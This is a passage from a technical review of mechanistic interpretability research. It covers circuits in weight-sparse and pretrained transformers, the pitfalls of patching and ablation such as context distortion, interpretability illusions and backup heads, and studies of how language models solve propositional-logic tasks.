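The second head uses the name as both query and key, so the final `current` attends to the `set()` token, which holds the same name, and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues call this a two-hop algorithm because information moves twice, but it follows only one assignment, so it is one hop in the sense used for the puzzles. The models in Wu and colleagues and in Exoo and colleagues also store a name beside its value, but they were trained only on variable problems, while this model learned the same arrangement from general Python code.

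The circuit uses four query/key channels and three value channels. Heads in these models usually have 16 channels of each kind, so two heads would have 32 of each. One of the value channels, channel 8 of head 73, carries the name. The seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and they are least sure of this one. They are "confident" in their account of how a model closes strings and "reasonably confident" in their account of how it counts brackets. For this circuit, they only "believe", from inspecting it, that the model works this way. They describe the circuit as partially interpretable and suspect it would be hard to understand without prompts written for the task.

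Another reason for caution is that the variable is always called `current` in this version of the task, so the circuit only has to recognise one name. Adding a line such as `other = ""` and still asking about `current` would better test whether the second head matches names in general.

### Why patching would have missed the name

Freezing nodes at their average identifies a part of this circuit that patching in values from the contrasting prompt would miss. Suppose a key channel at the `set()` token has the value 3 once the variable name has been copied there, and averages 0.2 over ordinary code (the numbers are illustrative). Freezing the channel at 0.2 breaks the match, so the search has to keep it. If we instead patched in its value from the prompt with `""`, the value would still be 3, because the variable is called `current` there too. The patch would have no effect, and the channel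 would seem irrelevant.

Wu and colleagues' root-value pairs have the same limitation. Gao and colleagues report that in early experiments, patching made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits.

### What channels show that heads don't

The string-closing circuit shows most clearly what the finer units add. A string that opens with `("` must close with a double quote, and one that opens with `('` with a single quote. An early MLP computes two numbers at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first number as its key, to find the quote, and the second as its value, to identify its type. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

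Patching the head and its values would not show that one number determines where the head reads and another what it writes. Wu and colleagues did separate names from numbers, but they needed labelled classifiers, and each set of directions mixed many channels.

Knowing which channels a circuit uses, and not just which heads, also lets researchers predict mistakes. In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. A nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80, which is less than the 0.05 that a flat list averages over 20. The circuit should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake, as do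 dense models of similar ability.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a short Python function to predict where in a text the weight matters. They then restored the weight only at those positions. A weight passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it at all other positions instead undid at most 25%, and the function worked reliably on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the model of Gao and colleagues passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a dense model. One neuron that responds to numbers had separate input weights for numbers of one, two and three digits.

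These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also test only nearby tokens, so they could not express a condition such as "this name was assigned a set earlier". The method is useful for studying neurons that detect local patterns, but it is little help in studying variable lookup.

### Smaller circuits and their necessity

To measure the effect of sparsity, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on their training data. They reduced both to the smallest circuits that reached a given loss on the tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

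The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary by fixing the nodes inside them at their average values and leaving the rest of the model running. The model then performed much worse on the tasks.

That result may not hold for every sparse model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model of GPT-2's size and tested circuits on four tasks. On two of them, including identifying who receives a gift, removing the circuit had almost no effect on the score or improved it. Their model was much less sparse, with about 68% of its weights at zero, and they ranked nodes with gradients. Gao and colleagues had found that learned switches give far smaller circuits than gradient rankings, so the difference may come from the method used to find the circuits as well as from the model.

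The search for circuits can give misleading results. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also ran the search on a nonsense task in which the circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, even though a model has no reason to contain a circuit for this task. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" was smaller, at about 10 nodes.

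One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit for the real task. It still worked because the search had removed its query and key channels but kept value channels that were active almost only on names. Drori froze nodes at zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages but may have made this difference from the full model worse. The variable-type circuit did keep its query and key channels, which counts in its favour, but a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to establish how the full model finds the answer.

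### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that these models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

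Size also limits this approach. The researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, though, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. The extra training compute is less of an obstacle for research on small transformers, since a model for a logic or assignment puzzle needs little compute even if training takes hundreds of times longer.

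Yan and colleagues avoid most of the training by starting from a model that is already trained. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices, so each unit between A and B takes input from a few channels and sends output to a few others. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then trained the nonzero entries further. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens of training, compared with 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens for their sparse model trained from scratch. The units can affect which tokens a head attends to. Removing one that feeds the queries of a head in layer 9 redirected most of that head's attention to the first token.

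### Making attention sparse after training

Another option is to leave the weights dense and reduce the number of links between token positions. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every head reads at least a little from every earlier position. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every link:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(A_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}.$$

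Here α is the usual attention weight, v is the value, and the gate A is either 0 or 1. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the model's loss stays below a target. For GPT-2, the target was 3.50, slightly above the original loss of 3.48. Only 0.22% of the gates remained open, which is fewer than ten per head in a 64-token sequence. OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44% open.

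The researchers then gave GPT-2 a string of letters followed by most of the same string, so that it had to copy the next letter. In the original model, 61 heads were needed to account for 90% of the logit difference, compared with 9 in the sparse model. Those nine had clean induction-like patterns, each reading from a fixed distance back. This comparison used a single prompt, and the reduction was smaller on other tasks, where the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones.

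Transcoder analysis normally takes the attention pattern as given, but having fewer links also makes it easier to study how that pattern arises. For the prompt `The opposite of "large" is`, 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small" passed through more than forty heads in the original model and five in the sparse model. With only five heads to study, Draye and colleagues could trace which features affected the heads' queries and keys, and begin to explain why these heads read from "large".

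### A testbed with known neurons

A third option is to make the activations sparse. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Its weights and attention are ordinary, but each MLP has 8,192 neurons and only the eight most active can contribute at any position. When a language model described each neuron and used the description to predict where it would be active, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

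The circuits are small here too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability, and removing them cut that probability to a fifth. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Because the researchers left all the attention heads running, these circuits don't explain how information moves between positions.

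The model is mainly used to test other methods, because each MLP's output has a known correct decomposition into eight vectors, one per active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one MLP, with 8,192 latents, of which eight could be active at once. They compared each neuron's vector with the closest latent direction, scoring a perfect match as 1. The SAE averaged 0.465 and a transcoder averaged 0.709.

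In the testbed, the SAE missed most of the directions even though its limit on active latents was exactly right, so a correct limit evidently doesn't guarantee a good match. This is relevant to the additive address, where a loose limit might explain the SAE's poor match. The two cases differ, though, since one concerns an attention head and the other an MLP.

### Whether dense models work the same way

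A readable circuit in a sparse model would be more useful if dense models had it too. Sparse and dense models show some signs of behaving alike. The same tokens tend to be hard for both, and both fail on long nested lists. But two models can make the same mistake for different reasons, so these similarities don't establish that they share a circuit.

When Draye and colleagues compared components directly, however, they found that only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after they made GPT-2's attention sparse. For individual links the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Further training had reorganised the computation, which they regard as the purpose of the method. The nine copying heads are therefore a circuit in the retrained model and at most a guide to how the original works.

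Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared dense and sparse models on propositional logic. Each model had to write the next step of a short proof in the language Lean, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from p and q. About eight of the ten highest-ranked heads seemed to be the same in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero. But many heads had equal scores, and the ranking broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. Breaking ties at random almost eliminated the overlap. Groups of connections overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

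Low overlap doesn't prove that the algorithms differ, because heads have no assigned roles before training and two models could carry out the same steps in different heads. In the pair of examples that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models used a similar route, from a few query and key channels through a small group of value channels to MLPs that favour the right proof step.

A dense model may not have units that match those of a sparse model, even if both use the same algorithm. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones.

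Gao and colleagues try to solve this problem with bridges, which translate between a dense model and a sparse one trained to accompany it. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one map turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones and another turns them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which run the first part of one model and the rest of the other, for matching the dense model's output. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the channels of a working model, so that model already contains the circuit connecting them.

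The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. Changing the quote-type channel from double to single sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that tracks how a line of code began had a weaker effect. These experiments show that a readable channel can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it in the same steps. Neither task requires finding a variable by name. The obvious next experiment is to do the same with the channel that carries `current` to the `set()` token and see whether a dense model still tracks the variable's type.

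## How a circuit claim can be wrong and how to check it

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate without being the one the model uses. The search on weight-sparse models showed this when it found a circuit for a nonsense task. Most mistakes of this kind have a known cause and a check that takes fairly little work.

### Attention patterns without a causal role

The quickest way to find candidate heads is to look for ones that attend to the right place. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested how well this works in three pretrained models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. One task was variable binding, in which a prompt such as "Mary lives in Rome. John lives in Paris. Mary lives in" should continue with "Rome".

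For each model, Xu picked the five heads whose attention best fitted the task, replaced each head's output with its average, and measured the model's accuracy. Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers, with induction heads, and with previous-token heads. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the original accuracy in the top row.

| Heads removed | Pythia (49.0%) | OLMo (79.0%) | OLMoE (91.0%) |
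|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen for this task | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Random, same layers | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |
| Induction | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |
| Previous-token | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |

In Pythia, the chosen heads were harmful. They attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, as many heads in these models do. In OLMoE, the chosen heads mattered little more than random heads. Previous-token heads had the largest effect in OLMo and OLMoE. This would make sense if these models also store a record of the name near its value, but Xu didn't test what information the heads carry.

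Xu tried excluding heads that attend mainly to the first token. In Pythia, this selected five heads, four of them new, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. In OLMo, the same filter discarded useful heads, and ablating their replacements lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Xu therefore recommends ablating every candidate head separately. Doing this for OLMo's original five showed that three helped, one had no effect, and one was harmful, since ablating it raised accuracy by 13 points.

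Ablating heads one at a time isn't enough to check a circuit claim, because the effects don't always add up. Removing any one of the five Pythia heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Those gains sum to at least 65 points, but accuracy could rise by at most 51, and removing all five heads together raised it by 37.4.

Comparing the chosen heads with a single random draw can mislead too. On a task of continuing sequences such as days of the week, removing the chosen heads from OLMo lowered performance by 80.5 points. Removing one random set from the same layer lowered it by 40.7, which makes the chosen heads look twice as important. The average over ten random draws was 57.5, because the heads were all in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads seriously harms performance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a companion paper, recommends at least five draws when the random effect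 is large or has an unexpected sign. Xu's ten-draw results cover the other three tasks but not variable binding.

### Overlap that depends on the method

Two models may seem to share a circuit because of how researchers extract and compare it. For their comparison of dense and sparse models, Sheng and Fu used nine logic tasks, four that need one proof rule and five that combine rules. They extracted three kinds of circuit, from a compact one to a graph that also included the components supplying each head's queries and keys. They measured overlap as the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items in both. These are their main results for the ten highest-ranked items in each list:

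| Comparison | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in a dense and a sparse model, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | – |
| The same heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
| Heads in both models, ranked by a gradient method without ties | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Groups of connections in both models | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Groups of connections, two extractions from one model | 0.78–0.80 | 0.75–0.77 |

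The last row shows why an overlap should be reported with its chance level. Random choices of the same size overlap almost as much, so a figure near 0.8 is only weak evidence that the extraction is repeatable. The order of the items, however, agreed more than chance would predict.

Sheng and Fu got a clearer result by removing components from the sparse model. They removed those that belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but to none of the matching single-rule circuits. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed above 99%. The model therefore uses these components for combined proofs, though on some tasks it stayed mostly accurate without them.

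### When the worse circuit gets the better score

To test a circuit, researchers usually replace every signal from outside it and measure how close the output stays to the full model's. But components inside the circuit may depend on those signals. Suppose a neuron in the circuit is active when its input exceeds 2. The circuit supplies 1 when some condition holds, and components outside the circuit always supply 1.5. The neuron still works if we replace the outside input with its average, but it never becomes active if we replace that input with zero, so a correct circuit can appear not to work.

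Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion and tested how often it leads to wrong choices. They took 14 circuits, four from published studies of pretrained models and ten from test models with known circuits. They made equal-sized variants of each circuit by swapping parts of it for parts outside it. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the higher-scoring one also gave the full model's answers more often on new prompts.

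In the four pretrained tasks, the worse variant scored higher in 4.4–7.8% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts. Replacing the outside signals with zeros raised this rate from 4.4% to 53.4% on the task of giving a war an end year later than its start year. On the task with Mary and John, averages did worse than zeros. When the researchers compared the published circuit with its variants, the wrong one scored higher in 33.9% of pairs with averages and 3.9% with zeros.

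The problem also affects circuits that automatic methods find. Among circuits from four such methods on the pretrained tasks, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, even with signals from other prompts. Geng and colleagues took 100 wrong rankings that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original outside signals, trying up to 50 selections for each ranking. This corrected 96 of the rankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

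The standard they used to decide which circuit was better also depends on an intervention. They counted a circuit's correct answers while replacing the signals from outside it, always with activations from other prompts. The high error rates for averages and zeros therefore partly reflect differences between kinds of replacement. A researcher can check for this by scoring a circuit under several kinds of replacement and seeing whether it still beats its rivals.

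### Activations the model never produces

Activations from real prompts can combine into a vector that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

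Three common methods have been found to produce activations that differ from the model's natural ones: shifting an activation by the average difference between two groups, replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping directions learned by distributed alignment search. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate a path the model doesn't normally use. Comparing patched activations with natural ones can show that they differ, but not whether the difference matters.

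Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how swapping part of a vector can activate an unused path. Imagine an activation with two coordinates. The first is +1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for another, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0, but later components would respond if it changed. Now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch replaces the part of the vector along v and keeps the rest:

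$$(-1, 0) + \big[v\cdot(1,0) - v\cdot(-1,0)\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate has become 1. A patch the other way gives (0, −1), so the second coordinate now shows which kind of prompt the patch came from, and the output changes accordingly. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, because no component reads the first and the second is 0 for both prompts. Yet patching along v makes it look as though the model had stored the kind of prompt in that direction and used it.

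To detect this, Makelov and colleagues take the direction, remove the part that doesn't affect the next weight matrix's output, and patch along what remains. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on directions for the order of the names Mary and John. Patching along a direction in one MLP lowered the logit difference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed that part. Patching the whole MLP raised the logit difference by 8%, which is also a warning sign. A direction in the residual stream passed the test, lowering the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, which supports the evidence from swapping names and numbers in the variable-binding model.

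### The dispute over the "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that the next matrix ignores, so the test can also reject a correct direction.

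The reply uses a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries x to the output, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. When the reply removes the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output and patches again, the output is only 1.8, so the correct direction appears to fail.

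The reply gets that figure because it doesn't rescale the remaining direction, which is shorter than 1. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 again and the correct direction passes, but so does the false direction, which mixes the first two hidden values. Both directions leave the same remainder because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, so this network is too simple to show whether the test works.

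In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components may contribute to the same task, so a component can be important if patching it nearly halves the logit difference, even if that alone doesn't change the answer. Either way, a claim about how the model normally gets its answer requires a path that is active without the patch.

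### Heads that make up for each other

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the right name to the output in the task with Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. A small example with illustrative numbers shows why removing one head at a time can miss this:

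| Removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Main head | 2.5 |
| Backup head | 3 |
| Both | 0 |

Removing the backup head has no effect while the main head is intact, but reduces performance by 2.5 once the main head is gone. Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on removing the right heads, and a researcher must know which these are before looking for backups.

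Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head always subtracts a third of what the main head adds. Removing the main head takes away 3 but also ends the subtraction of 1, so the logit difference falls by only 2, even though nothing has switched on to repair the damage.

Gradually weakening the main signal can help tell these explanations apart. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal drops below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the drop. Ahmad and colleagues did this in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded reliably, and lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the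 ten heads they could test followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

Some of the other heads could therefore still be real backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described both kinds of head in this circuit. Some normally oppose the answer and do so less after the ablation, while others contribute little until the main heads are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found partial compensation outside this task, for many late heads in Pythia-1B on ordinary text. Whichever explanation is right, a small effect from removing one head is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

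### Other training runs and other prompts

Training the same model again can produce a different circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 Small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. All were at least 98.9% accurate on the task with the two names. For each model, the study tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest one whose activations could carry the answer from one prompt to another. GPT-2 Small needed three heads and the other five models needed two. Under a stricter threshold, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

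Small models trained on the same task can also learn different circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained an attention-only transformer with three layers and one head per layer on a task that only an induction circuit could solve. This architecture can implement three such circuits, and the initial weights affected which one the model learned. The study identified the learned circuit by keeping only one circuit's parts at a time and measuring the loss. The two-hop model also has three layers with one head each, so it would be worth retraining it from different initial weights and repeating the analysis. Similar accuracy curves across seeds, like those of the variable-binding model, don't establish that the circuits match.

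The choice of prompts can affect which circuit is found as much as the seed does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split single tasks into variants, for example by sentence structure, and extracted a circuit for each. A circuit from one variant often failed on another. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that a search can return distinct circuits that are interchangeable, so different components don't always mean different mechanisms. Running each circuit on the other variant's prompts helps to tell whether the circuits are interchangeable or use different mechanisms.

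The choice of prompts can even determine whether a model seems able to do a task. Makelov and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small gives the right name the higher logit on over 99% of their prompts. Xu reports 57% for the same model, using a similar sentence but names chosen to be single tokens in the other three models.

### Models whose circuit is known in advance

If researchers build the circuit into a model, they can test whether a method finds it. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every component has a known job. Because these weights look unnatural, *InterpBench* (2024) trains new transformers to respond to patches as the compiled ones do, while discouraging components outside the circuit from affecting the output. It contains 85 such models, plus one built around a simplified circuit for the task with Mary and John. *Can Language Model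 Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) added descriptions of 163 components in 84 circuits, to test whether a language model can explain each component's role when given the circuit's location.

Geng and colleagues tested circuits in ten of these models. In nine, circuits found by one automatic method reproduced the model's answers slightly more often, on average, than the built-in circuit of the same size, so reproducing the answers doesn't identify the mechanism. Another measure can score a bad circuit higher than the real one. In one model, when zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit, the worse circuit scored higher on this measure in 71.7% of comparisons between the built-in circuit and its variants. In those cases, it gave the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

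A method that works on the test models may still fail on others. With signals from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher 8.7% of the time in the test models and 18.0% of the time among automatically found circuits in pretrained models.

Another kind of test uses data from a known process, but the circuit itself is unknown. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by a process with four hidden states, then tried to recover the probabilities of moving between states from the activations. When the visible symbols gave strong clues to the state, the error was 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. But an untrained transformer gave 0.120, so the method was finding structure that didn't come from training. When the clues were weaker, training lowered the error from 0.271 to 0.221. A sparse autoencoder didn't improve the recovery.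 Repeating an analysis on an untrained network takes little compute, and any claim that relies on probes or clusters should include this check.

### A checklist, applied to one claim

The table applies these checks to Xu's claim that OLMoE solves the binding task mainly through its previous-token heads.

| Question | Previous-token heads in OLMoE |
|---|---|
| Do the prompts rule out simpler methods? | Only partly: there are always two people, in fixed positions |
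| Does removing the components do more damage than removing several random sets of the same size and from the same layers? | The damage is large, but the random heads in the table match the five task heads |
| Does the result hold with zeros, averages and signals from other prompts? | Xu used only averages |
| If researchers patched part of a vector, does patching the whole component also work? | Not relevant, since Xu removed whole heads |
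| Did anyone look for backups or counterweights? | Not for this task |
| Did an intervention produce a specific new answer, such as the other city? | No |
| Does the circuit recur in other training runs and on other prompts? | Unknown: Xu used one trained model and one sentence pattern |

There is good evidence that OLMoE needs these heads to answer the questions. That evidence doesn't establish a binding circuit, because it doesn't show what information the heads pass on or which later heads use it.

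## Whether pretrained language models use the same circuits

A pretrained language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so it may not solve a logic puzzle the way a three-layer model trained on that puzzle does. *A Implies B* compared the two by studying Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B on the shorter logic problem, which has one operator rule, one simple rule and three facts. Each prompt opened with solved examples, six for Mistral and four for Gemma-2-9B, so that the models would answer with a short proof.

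### Four families of heads

The researchers changed the query, patched Gemma-2-9B one head at a time, and sorted the heads with large effects into four families. In the table, 19.11 means head 11 in layer 19, and the last column describes one head from each family.

| Family | Heads | Average attention of one head |
|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | 19.11: over 85% on the last variable of the right rule |
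| Rule moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | 23.6: about 50% on the query token |
| Fact processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | 26.12: about 60% on the right fact |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | 30.9: about 80% on the variable that starts the proof |

Suppose the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, B is false, and the query is C. At the query token, the locating heads find the rule that ends in C and store information about it. The moving heads copy this information to the final colon, where the model writes its answer. The fact heads there read mainly from "A is true", and the decision heads then attend to A.

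The percentages leave out attention to the solved examples, so a head could score highly in the table while attending mostly to those examples. The patching results are better evidence. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rules and patched the keys, three of the four keys with the largest effects belonged to locating heads (19.11, 22.5 and 23.12). When they swapped the truth values of A and B, the keys in the facts with the largest effects included those of two fact heads (25.7 and 26.12).

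The second experiment also found a head outside the circuit, 27.15, which seems to pass on information about truth values. So the 13 heads in the table aren't a complete list, even though they retained 94% of the logit difference.

Mistral-7B has a similar circuit of 14 heads, which retained 98% of the clean logit difference. Its clearest locating head puts 93% of its attention on the last variable of the correct rule. Removing the locating, moving or decision heads brought the logit difference to between −89% and −102% of its clean value, close to the baseline of −100%. Removing the fact heads, which also did the least damage in Gemma-2-9B, brought it only to −25%.

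Attention performs most of the computation in Gemma-2-9B, at least from the query onward, as the low patching scores of its later MLPs indicated. The pretrained models find the rule first and then a suitable fact, whereas the three-layer model first favours variables with a suitable truth value and brings in the rule in its last layer.

### What the 27B model adds

Gemma-2-27B has the same four families of attention heads, plus heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. The researchers found these operator heads by changing "or" to "and" while keeping one input true and the other false, so that the correct first token changed from A to B. Two heads in layer 23 had the largest direct effects on the decision heads. Some fact heads in this model also affect the output directly, whereas those in Gemma-2-9B affect it mostly through the decision heads.

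*A Implies B* presents the operator heads as a difference between the larger and the smaller model, but the models had different tasks. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B problems with both operators, but analysed Gemma-2-9B and Mistral only on "or" problems because those models did worse on "and". A model given only "or" problems doesn't need to check the operator, so the heads may be missing because of the prompts, not the model's size.

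None of the three pretrained models is very good at the puzzle, whereas the three-layer model gets every answer right on a longer version. The main text gives an accuracy of 70% for Mistral and 83% for Gemma-2-9B on the "or" version, and 86% for Gemma-2-27B on the full version. According to an appendix, however, the 27B model is nearly perfect, and Mistral's 70% applies to questions about the "or" rule, with 96% on the simple rule.

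### Eleven rules in three model families

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of logic on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is "True". The problems cover 11 rules, including De Morgan's laws, and some require the model to work out an intermediate result first.

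To find out when the models use each part of the prompt, the researchers replaced that part's activations with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the query in late layers, a pattern they call staged computation.

They then patched single tokens between two prompts that differed in one truth value. The effects were concentrated at the truth value in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the query in late layers. So information gathers at a few boundary tokens before it reaches the answer.

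The third finding, called fact retrospection, is that the original truth values still matter in late layers, after most of the information has moved elsewhere. The effect was larger for rules that were harder for the models, with an average correlation of 0.449 across the four models and two prompt orders.

The fourth is a division of labour among attention heads. Splitting heads attend to commas in early layers, transmission heads collect information at the end of each part, and fact-retrieval heads read from the truth values in middle to late layers. Chen and colleagues removed the top heads of each kind and measured the change in the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. These are the results for Qwen3-14B with the facts first:

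| Kind of head | 8 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.39 |
| Random, from the remaining heads | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

The heads with assigned roles clearly matter more than the others. Chen and colleagues also report that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads no matter how many heads they remove, but in this model transmission heads matter more when 8 or 16 are removed.

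The roles are much less distinct in the other two families. In Mistral, removing random heads also did serious damage. Llama's accuracy started at only 60.2% and fell to about 55% when the researchers removed eight heads of any kind. It stayed there even when they removed 64, as would happen if the model had begun giving every prompt the same answer.

In all these experiments, Chen and colleagues looked for the causes of correct answers, so they kept only pairs in which a model answered both prompts correctly. With the facts first, that was about 75% of pairs for the Qwen3 models, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so the pairs kept for Llama and Mistral may include many lucky guesses.

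To check that the stages don't just follow the layout of the prompt, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the expression before the facts. (Their abstract says they moved the query before the facts, but the query still comes last.) The order of the stages stayed the same. Their evidence that the variables in the expression look up their truth values in the middle layers also comes from this version. But causal masking prevents those variables from reading facts that come later, as the researchers themselves point out for the expression's last token. The effect they measured must therefore come from variable names elsewhere in the prompt.

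This study and *A Implies B* agree most closely on how models read the facts. Both describe heads in or near the second half of the network that read truth values from the facts, and both found that removing those heads hurts performance. The findings on boundary tokens also fit, since the locating heads in Mistral attend to the full stop after a rule as well as to its last variable. However, the one-step prompts of Chen and colleagues have only one expression, so a model doesn't need to locate the right one, and the study can't confirm the families of locating and moving heads.

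### Whether models wait for the question

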